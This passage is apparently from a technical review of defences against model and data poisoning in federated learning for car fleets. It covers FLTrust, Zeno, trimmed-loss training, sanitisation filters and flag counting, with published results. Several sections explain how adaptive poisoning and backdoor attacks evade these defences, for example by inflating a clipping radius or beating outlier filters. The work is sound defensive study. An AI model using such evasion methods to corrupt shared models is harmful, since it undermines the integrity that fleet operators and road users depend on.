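Since a flag is so often wrong, the server could treat it as a reason to investigate. *Federated Anomaly Analytics for Local Model Poisoning Attack* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that does this. It identifies suspects with a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the bulk of the updates. The server then asks each suspect for its encrypted training data and repeats the participant's training step using functional encryption, which allows the server to compute one agreed function of the data without seeing them. If the result equals the update the participant sent, the server clears the participant. Otherwise, it drops the update.

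An honest car from the snow passes this check because it computed its update from its data. When nobody attacks, the server clears every suspect and the result is the same as with plain averaging, which none of the filters above guarantees. Shi and colleagues report that, under strong attacks, accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST rose by a factor of 1.44 to 6.90.

The method needs no anomaly labels, trusted data or retraining, but it only loosely meets the condition that raw data stay on board, because encrypted examples leave the car. It also needs a trusted third party to issue the keys. The system's boundary may flag up to half of the participants. In a fleet, each flagged car would have to upload its images, which would bring back the bandwidth problem that federated learning was meant to avoid.

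Most importantly, the check verifies the computation, not the data. Shi and colleagues exclude data poisoning from the attacks they consider, and their method can't detect it. A car that trains correctly on doctored stop signs sends the update that its data produce, so it would pass the server's check, as would the honest car from the snow.

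## Testing updates against trusted or local data

A server with some clean examples can judge each update separately, without assuming that most participants are honest. It can train on those examples and check whether a participant's update points in a similar direction to its own, or it can apply the participant's update to the model and check whether the error on those examples rises. Neither test needs anomaly labels, because the examples are all clean. But both break the condition of no trusted data, because someone has to vouch for the examples and renew them as roads and weather change.

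### FLTrust

*FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) gives the server a small, clean set of labelled examples, called the root dataset, which holds 100 examples by default. The server trains on this set alongside the participants.

1. The server sends out the model w, trains its own copy on the root dataset and obtains its own update g₀.
2. Participant i trains on its data and sends the update gᵢ.
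3. The server computes the cosine of the angle between the two, cᵢ = ⟨gᵢ, g₀⟩ / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖g₀‖), and sets the participant's trust score to max(0, cᵢ).
4. It rescales every update to the length of its own: ḡᵢ = (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) gᵢ.
5. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score, and adds the result (times a learning rate α) to w:

g = Σᵢ max(0, cᵢ) ḡᵢ / Σᵢ max(0, cᵢ)

For example, a model might have two parameters and a server update of (1, 0). One car sends (2, 0), which has a cosine of 1 with the server update and is rescaled to (1, 0). Another sends (3, 4), which has a cosine of 0.6 and is rescaled to (0.6, 0.8). A poisoned car sends (−10, 0), which has a cosine of −1 and so has no influence. The average of the rescaled updates, weighted by cosine, is (0.85, 0.3). However, a fourth, honest car that has learned something the root dataset doesn't cover might send (0, 5), which would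 also be ignored because its cosine is 0.

The merged update can never point against the server's own, because every term in it has a positive cosine with the server's update. But an attacker can still push it sideways. If the poisoned car sends (1, −1) instead, it gets a trust score of 0.71 and the merged update becomes (0.81, −0.01), which cancels the second car's contribution to the second parameter.

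Cao and colleagues measured the following accuracies on CIFAR-10 with 20 of 100 participants malicious. The last row gives the success rate of a backdoor attack.

| | Mean | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 84% | 46% | 76% | 75% | 82% |
| Flipped labels | 79% | 44% | 73% | 55% | 82% |
| Attack designed for the trimmed mean and median | 19% | 49% | 28% | 25% | 80% |
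| Attack designed for FLTrust | 10% | 42% | 31% | 18% | 80% |
| Backdoor success | 100% | 7% | 96% | 96% | 2% |

FLTrust loses two points here when nobody attacks, far fewer than the robust averages lose. The backdoor attackers trained on poisoned images and multiplied their updates by 100. FLTrust ignores the length of an update, so its result would have been the same without the multiplication.

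FLTrust needs both the clipping and the rescaling. In tests on unevenly spread MNIST data, it reached 95 per cent accuracy with no attack. Without the clipping, accuracy was 72 per cent with no attack and about 10 per cent under most attacks. Without the rescaling, the enlarged backdoor updates reduced accuracy to 6 per cent. Adding the server's own update to the average, with a trust score of 1, did little harm in most tests, but accuracy fell to 6 per cent under the attack designed for FLTrust.

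FLTrust requires the server to do one extra training run and compute n cosine similarities, but adds no work for participants. Like the filters that compare updates, it can't be combined with ordinary secure aggregation.

### How good the clean set has to be

Cao and colleagues prove a bound that holds for any number of malicious participants. With probability at least 1 − p,

‖w(t) − w*‖ ≤ (1 − ρ)ᵗ ‖w(0) − w*‖ + 12αΔ/ρ, where Δ = σ √(2/m) √(d log 6 + log(3/p))

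Here w* is the best model, m the number of root examples, d the number of parameters, σ a measure of gradient noise, and ρ a constant that must lie between 0 and 1. Halving the permanent error takes about four times as many root examples. For a model with 50 million parameters and 100 root examples, Δ is about 1,300σ, so the bound is too loose to be useful at that size. The bound also assumes that the error has a single minimum and, more importantly, that the root dataset and every participant's data come from the same distribution.

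In experiments with 50 to 500 root examples, 100 were enough to withstand the attacks, and more brought only slight gains. How closely the examples matched the participants' data mattered far more than their number. The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 as a growing share of the 100 root images came from a single class.

| Share from one class | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
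| No attack | 82% | 82% | 82% | 79% | 10% | 10% |
| Flipped labels | 82% | 81% | 80% | 76% | 10% | 10% |
| Attack designed for FLTrust | 80% | 80% | 73% | 32% | 10% | 10% |

When 80 per cent of the reference images came from one class, the model was no better than guessing even when everyone was honest, so a bad reference can be worse than none. That reference still contained about 20 images from the other nine classes, whereas a carmaker's set may have no images of some conditions. For example, a model that recognises 50 kinds of sign in four kinds of weather has to deal with 200 combinations, and a set of 100 images must miss at least half of them.

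The well-matched root datasets were also easier to get than they would be in a fleet. Cao and colleagues drew them at random from the same pool as the participants' data, which a carmaker can't do if no raw data may leave the cars. They suggest that employees could produce the examples, as Google's do by typing on its keyboard. A carmaker's employees could drive test cars, but mostly on roads near where they work. If a speed limit later changes from 60 to 80, updates from cars that have seen the new limit will point away from a reference trained on the old one, so FLTrust will give those cars the least weight.

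Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if the root dataset itself contains poison, for instance from an insider.

### Scoring an update by its effect on the error

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, score an update by what it does to the model. In their notation each participant sends a gradient u, which the server subtracts:

score(u) = L(w) − L(w − γu) − ρ‖u‖²

L is the average error on a few examples that the server draws, γ is the step size and ρ is a penalty on long updates. The server ranks the participants by score, drops the lowest b and averages the updates from the rest, where b must be at least the number of bad participants. The server draws its examples only after the updates have arrived, so attackers can't tailor their updates to those examples.

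Xie and colleagues tested Zeno on CIFAR-10 with 20 participants, making 8 and then 12 of them faulty with either flipped labels or reversed gradients. With 12 faulty, Zeno was the only rule that converged in every test. Four examples per round were enough, and even one worked, but the server has to draw new examples each round from the true distribution of the training data. Even in the tests where participants' data differed, the server knew the entire dataset. This suits a server that distributes the training data itself, but not a fleet whose recordings stay on board.

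Zeno needs all the updates of a round before it can rank them. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno++*, removed that restriction, which would help with cars that come online at different times. The server computes a gradient v on a validation set, rescales each arriving gradient g to the length of v, and accepts it if

γ⟨v, g⟩ − ρ‖g‖² ≥ −γε

where ε sets how much harm the server tolerates. Since g and v have the same length, this is equivalent to

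cos(v, g) ≥ ρ/γ − ε/‖v‖²

Zeno++ is therefore a test of direction like FLTrust, except that an update counts fully or not at all.

The convergence bound shows what a poor match costs. For smooth error functions, the average squared gradient over T accepted updates is at most

(L(w₀) − L*) / (α√γ T) + (√γ/α) · O(k²V₁ + V₃ + ε)

V₃ is the expected squared difference between the validation gradient and the true one, k is the maximum age of v, counted in updates, V₁ bounds the squared length of the gradients, and α is a constant tied to ρ. Xie and colleagues point out that smaller steps shrink the second term. But their theorem also requires ρ ≥ α√γ, and with ε = 0 an update can pass only if ρ ≤ γ. These two conditions make √γ/α at least 1, so longer training does not remove the error from the mismatch.

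Xie and colleagues propose getting the validation set from a trusted third party, or from trusted participants who upload some of their data with noise added. The second option relaxes the requirement that raw data stay on the device.

### Error rates and a participant's own data

A server with a labelled test set can also try the merged model with and without each participant. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) introduced this as error-rate rejection. For participant i the server computes

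Eᵢ = (error rate with all updates) − (error rate with all updates except i's)

The server drops the f participants with the largest Eᵢ, even if nobody is attacking, and applies a robust rule to the rest. A variant uses the loss instead of the error rate. This makes sense for a small test set, because with 200 images the error rate changes in steps of half a percentage point, and one car in a hundred will often not change it at all. Cao and colleagues report that using clean data in this way was ineffective in many cases.

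Participants that exchange models directly have no server to keep a test set, but each has its own data. *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* (Raynal and Troncoso, 2024) describes RD-SVM, in which a participant rejects a received model if its loss on the participant's own examples is higher than that of the participant's current model. The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)) for a label y of +1 or −1 and a model output f(x), which also penalises correct answers with a margin below 1.

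Testing updates on a car's own recordings requires no trusted outside party, but the recordings must be reliable. If the car has driven past a doctored sign, it may reject clean models and accept poisoned ones. If it has only driven in the city, it will reject a model that has improved on mountain roads but become slightly worse in traffic.

All five methods work without anomaly labels and without retraining. They differ on the other two conditions.

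| Method | Reference | Trusted data | Raw data stay on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | direction of the server's own update | small labelled set | yes, if the server collects its own set |
| Zeno | change in loss | fresh examples in every round | no, if the examples come from participants |
| Zeno++ | direction of a validation gradient | small labelled set | only partly, if trusted participants upload noisy data |
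| Error-rate rejection | error rate with and without the update | labelled test set | yes, if the server collects its own set |
| RD-SVM | loss on the participant's own data | each participant trusts its own | yes |

### The case against testing updates at all

Raynal and Troncoso argue that no such test can do what its users want. They formalise the test as a rule by which a participant or server accepts an update u if R(u, D) < τ, where D is the full range of situations in which the model will be used and τ is a threshold. They find that almost every function R in the literature belongs to one of two classes.

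A distance test measures how far the update lies from a reference u*:

R(u, D) = Δ(u, u*)

Krum and norm limits are distance tests, and Raynal and Troncoso count FLTrust among them. A behaviour test compares what the two do, with π standing for an error rate or a loss:

R(u, D) = π(u; D) − π(u*; D)

Zeno, error-rate rejection and RD-SVM fall into this class. (Zeno++ shows that the border is thin, since it starts from a behaviour test and ends up comparing directions.)

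One definition of robustness uses a game. A challenger obtains one benign and one malicious update, secretly picks one and shows it to participant P. P must decide whether the update is benign or malicious, using its own data S and whatever else it can observe. Its advantage, Adv_R(τ; S, D), is 1 if it is always right. In a second game, P must use S alone to produce a model whose error on D is within ε of the best possible. Its advantage in this game is Adv_L(ε; S, D). P's learning potential, which is what it stands to gain from cooperating, is how much this second advantage would increase if it had everyone's data.

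Their theorem on distance tests states that

if Adv_R(τ; S, D) = 1 for some τ, then Adv_L(ε; S, D) = 1 for every ε

A participant P whose distance test never errs has nothing to learn from the others. According to the proof sketch, choosing a perfect u* and τ takes the same knowledge as recognising updates that improve the model. P could then search the updates near u* without help until it found one that solves the task.

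If the test errs, some harmful updates lie within τ, and an attacker can send one every round. Over T rounds, these can add up to a shift of up to τT, so an attacker whose target is at distance Z needs at least Z/τ rounds. Lowering τ slows the attack but also slows honest learning, because honest updates have to fit within the same limit.

For behaviour tests, Raynal and Troncoso define an update as malicious if R(u, D) > τ. P can't compute R on all of D, so it uses R(u, S) instead. They prove that Adv_R is then proportional to Adv_L. The argument depends on how well S represents D. If every model's error on S is within ε of its error on D, P can judge updates well, but the model with the lowest error on S also has an error on D within 2ε of the best model's, so P could have trained alone. If P would gain a lot from others, S must fail to represent some part of D, and P misjudges updates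 there, so those with the most to learn from others are the worst at judging updates.

### The experiments

Raynal and Troncoso tested distance rules with an attacker who sees the other updates and sends the update that would make the plain average equal a chosen target, in this case a model with all parameters at zero. They tried this attack against Multi-Krum, self-centred clipping and a norm limit of 1.

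The experiment used MNIST and 20 participants, two of them malicious. When the data were spread unevenly among participants, they learned nothing in 50 rounds under any of the rules tested, and under Multi-Krum the model ended up close to the attacker's target. When the data were spread evenly, the participants learned, but their models still drifted towards the target. The Multi-Krum result is surprising because an update that cancels all the others should lie far from them, and Multi-Krum is designed to drop such updates.

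Self-centred clipping showed most directly the trade-off between resisting an attacker and learning from other participants. With a radius of 0.5, the attacker made hardly any progress in 50 rounds, but the participants learned nothing even without an attack. With a radius of 5, they learned quickly, but the attacker had almost complete control just before the end. When each participant set its radius from the observed spread of updates, the attacker could nearly triple the radius by first sending updates that increased the spread.

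In one experiment, eleven simulated vehicles, one of them malicious, learned to predict the steering angle from photographs of the road. The models trained with Multi-Krum and the norm limit always predicted 0°, and those trained with self-centred clipping predicted angles that were much too small. The error was about 0.25, compared with 0.107 in the study that introduced the task. That study trained for 3,000 rounds and this one for only 300, so the attack may not explain the whole gap. In a similar test on diabetes, the error rate of 32 per cent matched the best published figure, even though the model predicted that every patient was healthy.

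In behaviour tests, nine of ten participants each held between 5 and 15 per cent of MNIST, and the tenth judged their updates using RD-SVM or error-rate rejection. As the tenth participant received more data, its judgements improved and its learning potential fell, as predicted. With a random 10 per cent of the data, it accepted 31.5 per cent of harmful updates under RD-SVM and 36.9 per cent under error-rate rejection. When it had data for only two digits, about half of the updates it accepted should have been rejected. A server judging the updates had the same problem.

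All ten participants were honest, so these rates don't mean that a third of attacks would succeed. An update counted as "harmful" if it scored worse than the threshold on the full dataset. Many such updates may have been only very slightly harmful, and misjudging those would do little damage. Raynal and Troncoso expect a real attacker to evade the check more often, which is plausible for a carefully designed update but less so for a crude one.

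### Judging is easier than learning, up to a point

The theorem on distance tests applies only to a test that never errs, so it doesn't cover one that is right 99% of the time. The search in its proof could also take too long for any computer to finish. In practice, a carmaker would accept a limit on the damage attackers can do. Two attackers among 20 participants who each push by τ move a plain average by 0.1τ per round, while the 18 honest participants can move it by up to 0.9τ if they agree. The attackers have more influence than the honest participants when honest updates cancel one another out, because the data differ or training is nearly finished. This agrees with the bounds of Allouah and colleagues.

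A stronger objection to the claim about behaviour tests is that checking one model takes far fewer examples than finding a good one. With 1,000 random test images, a fixed model's measured error rate is within 4.3 percentage points of its true error rate 95 per cent of the time, however many parameters it has. A large network trained on the same 1,000 images would perform poorly. The proof sketch does not account for this difference because it requires S to be representative for every possible model, whereas a judge only has to assess the few models it receives.

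FLTrust provides evidence for the objection, since the server's 100 root images were evidently good enough for judging updates even though they trained a weaker model on their own. On the uneven MNIST data, a model trained on those images alone reached 79 per cent accuracy. When the server used them only to judge participants' updates, accuracy was 95 per cent without an attack and 94 per cent under the attack designed against FLTrust.

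However, those images were a fair sample of all ten digits, so the objection holds only for the amount of data, not its coverage. A participant with only summer images can't judge an update learned in snow, however many images it has. In that case, the participant that most needs help is the worst judge.

Newer methods, such as BR-DRAG, still use references. FLTrust was the most robust in the 2026 tests by Mouri and colleagues, but the participants' data in those tests mostly followed one distribution, so a single reference could represent everyone.

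### References without hand-labelled images

A simulator could fill gaps in the reference data. It can render a stop sign in snow and label it correctly, because it placed the sign there. Someone would still have to vouch for the simulator, but not for each image, so this trusted data would be easier to renew. The difference between rendered and real images would act like V₃ in the bound for Zeno++. A simulator good enough to judge snow updates reliably might also be good enough to train on, which is Raynal and Troncoso's dilemma again, although judging updates should require a less accurate simulator than training does. An image generator trained on the fleet's own data would be riskier, since it could reproduce the poison.

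Unlabelled recordings can serve as a reference if the training needs no labels. In self-supervised learning, which RISE plans to use, the server could compute the reference update g₀ from its own recordings and proceed as in FLTrust. Somebody would have to check the recordings for tampering but would not have to label them. Attackers could not flip labels in such training, but they could still alter the inputs.

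For a model that does learn from labels, the server could use the current model to label the images, but those labels would repeat the model's mistakes. If the model already mistakes 80 per cent of stop signs for speed limit signs, the server will favour updates that reinforce this error. The server could instead check how often the participants' models agree on the unlabelled images, but it would then depend again on an honest majority.

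### Attackers who can only corrupt data

Raynal and Troncoso assume that a malicious participant can send any update. In their main attack, it also sees the other participants' updates first or estimates them from earlier rounds. A car running the carmaker's unaltered software can't do either. An attacker who can only change the images on the car's disk couldn't deliberately make it send the negative sum of its neighbours' updates. The experiments on steering and diabetes therefore provide little evidence about doctored road signs.

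Part of the argument still holds, because a distance test can't distinguish a car that trains on doctored signs from one with unusual but genuine data.

They also leave out defences that participants apply to their own data, such as cleaning it before training, because a malicious participant would skip them. This is reasonable for Byzantine participants, but the omission matters a great deal for a fleet with well-protected software, because the judge in both games sees only an update, while a program inside the car can inspect the images.

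## Cleaning the data on each device

A car can inspect its own images before it trains on them, which a server could do only if the raw data left the car. Local inspection helps when the car follows the training protocol but its data are bad, perhaps because a sensor is faulty, a supplier's software attaches wrong labels or someone has put a sticker on a sign. The car can drop individual examples, such as images of a doctored sign, and still train on the rest. But without anomaly labels, it has to work out from the data which examples to drop.

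### Removing outliers

The simplest method removes examples that lie far from the others. Comparing raw pixels works poorly, since two pictures of the same stop sign can differ in almost every pixel. A car would instead compare features, the numbers that a late layer of a neural network computes from an image. Images with similar content tend to have similar features.

1. Divide the examples into classes by their labels.
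2. Give each example a score, such as the distance from its features to those of its fifth-nearest neighbour.
3. For each class, choose a threshold that a fixed share of the examples exceeds, such as 5 per cent.
4. Remove those examples and train on the rest.

Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, measured each training example's distance from a small set of trusted examples, and used the same set to choose the thresholds for removing outliers. In a test on a spam filter with 200 trusted emails, adding poisoned emails equal to 20 per cent of the training set raised the error rate from 11.2 to 19.5 per cent, and removing outliers brought it back to 11.4. In a test on handwritten 1s and 7s, the same amount of poison raised the error from 3.7 to 39.1 per cent, and a strict threshold reduced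 it to 7.9. Without any poison, that threshold raised the error slightly, to 4.4 per cent.

These attacks moved the inputs far outside the normal range, which made them easy to detect. Flipped labels were much harder to detect because the inputs remained normal.

### When bad examples distort the filter

A car without trusted examples has to set its thresholds using the same data it is cleaning. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tests five filters that work this way. Each computes its statistics from the clean and poisoned data together, then removes the highest-scoring 5 per cent of examples in each class. In the table, μ is the centre of a class.

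| Filter | Score of an example with input x and label y |
|---|---|
| L2 | distance from x to μ of class y |
| Slab | the same distance, measured only along the line between the two class centres |
| Loss | error on the example of a model trained on all the data |
| SVD | length of the part of x outside the main directions in which the data vary |
| k-NN | distance from x to its fifth-nearest neighbour |

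The attacker added bad examples equal to 3 per cent of the clean data, so a filter that removed 5 per cent could in principle have caught them all. Yet the test error rose from 3 to 24 per cent on the Enron spam dataset and from 12 to 29 per cent on IMDB film reviews. Koh and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it raised the error considerably under all five filters.

The k-NN, SVD and loss filters failed because they depend heavily on small groups of examples. If several bad examples resemble one another, each has close neighbours, the main directions of the data shift towards them, and the model learns to fit them, so the examples' scores fall. The L2 and slab filters are steadier, because 3 per cent of the data can hardly move a class centre, but they failed because they measure so little about each example that harmful ones can still fall within the accepted range.

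In a car, the first problem could arise without an attacker planning it, because a camera records many almost identical frames. Suppose a car films a doctored sign in 30 consecutive frames and an overturned lorry in three. Every sign frame has at least five close neighbours, but each lorry frame has only two, so its fifth-nearest neighbour shows some other scene. The k-NN filter would therefore keep the sign frames and remove the lorry frames.

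The size of the damage reflects an attacker who knew the clean training data, the test set and how the model would be trained. The models were also linear, and two sets of images (1s and 7s, and dogs and fish) were much less vulnerable than the texts. The harm was far smaller when the attacker could flip labels but not change inputs. Koh and colleagues consider outlier detectors well suited to bad examples that arise independently, such as those caused by natural noise. So these filters may cope with scattered sensor errors even though they fail against a coordinated attack.

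### Trimmed-loss training

The loss filter trains a model on everything, drops the examples that it fits worst, and trains once more. Trimmed-loss training repeats this several times. If a car has m examples and wants to keep a share α of them, the objective is

minimise Σ ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ) over the parameters w and the set S, where the sum runs over i in S and |S| = ⌊αm⌋

Here ℓ is the loss on one example, and S is the set of examples to keep. Solving this exactly is intractable in general, so *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (Shen and Sanghavi, 2018) alternates between solving for each of the two unknowns.

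1. Train the model on all the examples.
2. Compute the loss of every example and keep the αm examples with the lowest losses.
3. Train again on those alone.
4. Return to step 2, where an example dropped earlier can come back.

The method relies on the fact that neural networks tend to fit clean examples sooner than bad ones. Shen and Sanghavi therefore stop training early in the first rounds, before the model memorises the wrong labels.

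For example, a model y = wx with squared loss has six training examples, two of which have wrong labels. The correct weight is w = 2. Because α is two thirds, the model keeps four of the examples.

| x | y | Loss at w = 1.23 (fitted to all six) | Loss at w = 2.07 (second fit) | Loss at w = 2 (third fit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 (wrong) | 7.67 | 3.74 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.37 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 5.33 | 0.04 | 0 |
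| 4 | 8 | 9.47 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 14.79 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 (wrong) | 54.53 | 153.76 | 144 |

The first fit is so far off that the correct example with x = 5 has a higher loss than the wrong one with x = 1. The model drops the examples with x = 5 and x = 6, and the second fit is much better. Now the two wrong examples have the highest losses, so the model restores x = 5 and drops x = 1, which makes the third fit exactly right.

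For linear regression, the trimmed-loss objective has a breakdown point of one half. Shen and Sanghavi prove that if enough of the data is clean and α is below the clean share, each round of their method at least halves the distance to the correct parameters, apart from an error due to noise that more data doesn't remove.

They then tested the method on CIFAR-10. In the systematic case below, all the mislabelled examples in a class have the same wrong label, as when someone relabels stop signs as speed limit signs.

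| Wrong labels | Share correct | Accuracy without trimming | With trimming | Trained on correct labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic | 60% | 62.0% | 81.0% | 90.1% |
| Systematic | 90% | 86.6% | 90.0% | 91.7% |
| Random | 30% | 49.6% | 64.7% | 85.8% |
| Random | 70% | 73.6% | 88.2% | 90.7% |

Repeating the trimming improves accuracy when many labels are wrong. On a small sample of MNIST with 40 per cent systematic errors, accuracy rose from 66.7 per cent without trimming to 74.3 per cent after one round and 85.0 per cent after five.

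In these tests the researchers knew the share of correct labels and set α five points below it, but in a car that share would be unknown and α would have to be a guess. On the MNIST sample with 90 per cent correct labels, accuracy was 92.4 per cent without trimming, 92.7 per cent with α five points below the true share, and 90.6 per cent with α fifteen points below it. Shen and Sanghavi suggest choosing α by cross-validation (testing each value on held-out data), but a car's held-out data could contain the same errors.

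Trimming also worked against a backdoor planted with 250 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. With α = 0.98, the attack success rate fell from 96–98 per cent to about 1 per cent or less, but the defence performed poorly without stopping early. Repeating the trimming also does not fix the weakness that Koh and colleagues found, because it may never remove bad examples that the first model already fits well.

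The method doesn't need task labels either, which matters for fleets that learn from unlabelled recordings. When Shen and Sanghavi trained an image generator on a mixture of 70 per cent digits and 30 per cent clothing, the share of digits among the images the method kept rose to 97 per cent after five rounds.

### Autoencoders that tolerate bad examples

The autoencoders described earlier check for unusual updates, but a car can also use one to check its own images. An ordinary autoencoder misses flipped labels because its input is only the image. *Classification Auto-Encoder based Detector against Diverse Data Poisoning Attacks* (Razmi and Xiong, 2021) therefore adds a classifier to the autoencoder's middle layer. The first version, CAE, needs clean training data, but the second, CAE+, does not.

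1. Train a plain autoencoder on all the images, good and bad.
2. Train another autoencoder with a classifier attached, and stop early so that the classifier learns the common pattern and not the wrong labels.
3. Give each example the score 0.66 × (reconstruction error of the first network) + 0.34 × (classification loss of the second).
4. Fit two bell curves to the scores and remove the examples in the group with the higher scores.

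An altered image raises the first term and a flipped label raises the second. The networks must be separate because reconstruction takes longer to learn than classification, so a single network would either reconstruct images badly or memorise the wrong labels.

With a tenth of the data poisoned, the strongest attack could reduce a classifier's accuracy to 60 per cent. On the digits 4 and 0, filtering with CAE+ restored accuracy to almost the 99 per cent reached without poisoning. Razmi and Xiong state that CAE+ can be trained on data with up to 30 per cent poison, but they tested that share only on pictures of aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10. All their tasks had two classes, the final classifiers were support vector machines rather than neural networks, and the attacks included no backdoors. Unlike those of Koh and colleagues, the attacks did not take the filter into account. As in FLANDRE,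 fitting two bell curves could also make a car with only clean data discard its least typical examples.

### Starting from a few verified examples

More recent filters include FLARE (2025) and *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, October 2026). FLARE examines the activations in every layer of a network, splits the dataset into two clusters and removes the more stable one. It needs no verified examples, whereas *SAGE* assumes that an expert has already checked 22 images, of which 20 are clean (two from each class) and two are poisoned.

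SAGE uses a network trained on a separate public dataset to turn each image into a list of features z. It then compares a new image with the verified ones:

p = Σⱼ gⱼ exp(τ cos(z, zⱼ)) / Σⱼ exp(τ cos(z, zⱼ))

Here gⱼ is 1 if verified image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ sets how much extra weight the nearest images get. SAGE removes the new image if p is at least 0.5. With τ = 13, an image that is equally similar to all 20 clean images is removed only if its cosine similarity to the two poisoned images is higher by about 0.18. The appendix gives τ as 13.0 in one place and 3.5 in another for what appears to be the same configuration, and at 3.5 the difference would have to be 0.66.

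The next table shows results for a clean-label attack designed to make the model misclassify one chosen image. The attack used 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and succeeded in 95 per cent of trials when there was no defence. Deep k-NN, Meta-Sift and EPIC do not require verified examples. Deep k-NN removes an image if its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours. Meta-Sift ranks images by how likely they are to be clean, and EPIC removes images whose gradients are isolated from the rest.

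| Filter | Images removed | Poisoned images among them | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5% |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 10% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 51 | 40% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5% |

Two verified poisoned images clearly make detection much more precise. The success rates are less informative, since with 20 trials the difference between 5 and 10 per cent is a single trial. It's also odd that accuracy fell from 94.9 to 90.1 per cent when Deep k-NN removed fewer than one image in 200. The training may have differed in some other way, which could also explain part of the drop in attack success.

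FLARE reduced the success rate of four backdoor attacks to between 5 and 10 per cent, but the model's accuracy was only 46 to 55 per cent. SAGE kept accuracy at 93 per cent or more, but the attacks still succeeded in 13 to 46 per cent of cases. Activation Clustering, an older filter that doesn't use verified examples, stopped one of the four attacks almost completely, but the other three still succeeded in at least 89 per cent of cases.

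The verified images must cover every class. When Han and colleagues chose the clean ones at random rather than in equal numbers from each class, SAGE removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200. They also cite a study in which professional inspectors missed over 86 per cent of poisoned images that had altered inputs but correct labels, so even 22 images may be hard to verify reliably. Han and colleagues did not test attackers who deliberately make their poisoned images unlike one another.

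| Method | No anomaly labels | No trusted data | Raw data stay on board | No full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier removal with trusted examples | yes | no | yes, if the carmaker supplies the examples | yes |
| Outlier removal fitted to the car's own data | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Trimmed-loss training | yes | yes | yes | only if cars trim during normal rounds |
| CAE+ | yes | yes | yes | yes |
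| SAGE | no | no | yes, if the carmaker supplies the examples | yes |

### What cleaning would cost a car

These experiments used emails, film reviews and small pictures, so the storage and computation a car would need have to be estimated. Suppose a car stores 10,000 images and computes 512 features for each. The features take up about 20 megabytes, far less than the images. Finding every image's nearest neighbours takes about 50 billion multiplications, which a driving computer could manage while the car is parked. Paudice and colleagues also tested a faster score that compares each example with only 20 randomly chosen ones. This would reduce the number of comparisons by a factor of 500, and in their spam test it raised the error under the heaviest attack only from 11.4 to 11.6 per cent. Computing the features probably takes more computation than comparing them. SAGE took four minutes for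 50,000 small images, but it ran on a powerful graphics card.

Trimmed-loss training takes much more computation in its original form, because Shen and Sanghavi trained the CIFAR-10 model eight times, four of them with early stopping. A car could instead use the shared model to compute the loss of each local example at the start of a round and train only on those with the lowest losses. A training pass takes roughly three times as much computation as computing the losses alone, so a car that makes five training passes per round would do about 7 per cent more work. But Shen and Sanghavi chose full retraining for neural networks because bad examples can distort a single step more easily than a whole training run. If the shared model is already poisoned, the poisoned examples will also have low losses.

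Many cars would have too few examples for the statistics to work. A car with eight pictures of a rare sign can't remove 5 per cent of them, because that is less than one picture. If it has only four, each picture's fifth-nearest neighbour must show something else.

Some faults affect all or most of a car's data. If dirt on the lens blurs every image, no image is an outlier. If a supplier's software mislabels a certain sign nine times out of ten, the correct labels are the unusual ones, and the filter will remove them. A comparison with the shared model could reveal such a fault, unless most other cars have it too.

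Rare events, like poison, have high losses because the model hasn't learned to fit them. If 20 of a car's 1,000 images are doctored and 30 show an accident, a filter that drops the 50 images with the highest losses may remove them all. Without the doctored images, it would still drop 50, including most or all of the accident images. In Shen and Sanghavi's theory for mixed data, where different groups of examples follow different rules, trimming likewise settles on one group and treats the rest as errors. A car could set its high-loss images aside and use them later if the shared model comes to fit them, but they would take up storage in the meantime.

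A Byzantine car can skip all of these filters or send an update unrelated to the cleaned data, so the server still needs its own defence.

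## Following participants over time as data and membership change

A single update is weak evidence of whether the car that sent it is honest, because an honest car can send a strange update by chance and a careful attacker can send one that looks normal. If the server keeps a record of each car, evidence from many rounds can add up to a fairly reliable judgement. This works only if the car stays long enough, keeps the same identity and goes on behaving as before, and cars on the road may do none of these.

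### Three flags in five rounds

Suppose a filter flags an honest vehicle with probability 0.1 in each round and a poisoned one with probability 0.6, and that flags in different rounds are independent. A server that excluded vehicles after a single flag would lose a tenth of the honest ones in the first round and still keep 40 per cent of the poisoned ones. If it waits for three flags, the probability that it excludes a vehicle within n rounds is

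P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where the sum runs over k from 3 to n

Here p is 0.1 or 0.6, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k rounds out of n.

| Rounds the vehicle takes part in | Honest vehicles excluded | Poisoned vehicles excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 68.3% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 98.8% |
| 20 | 32.3% | nearly 100% |
| 50 | 88.8% | nearly 100% |

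In a fleet of 1,000 with 50 poisoned vehicles, five rounds would remove about 34 poisoned vehicles and eight honest ones, far better than one round can do. But the rule never removes a vehicle that leaves after two rounds, whatever it sends. The bottom rows show that if flags never expire, the server eventually excludes almost every vehicle, so it has to discard old flags or compare the number of flags with the number of rounds.

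The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the example, because a car with unusual data looks suspicious in every round. If the filter flags such cars 40 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example with snow, the three-flag rule removes 32 per cent of them after five rounds and a larger share after more rounds.

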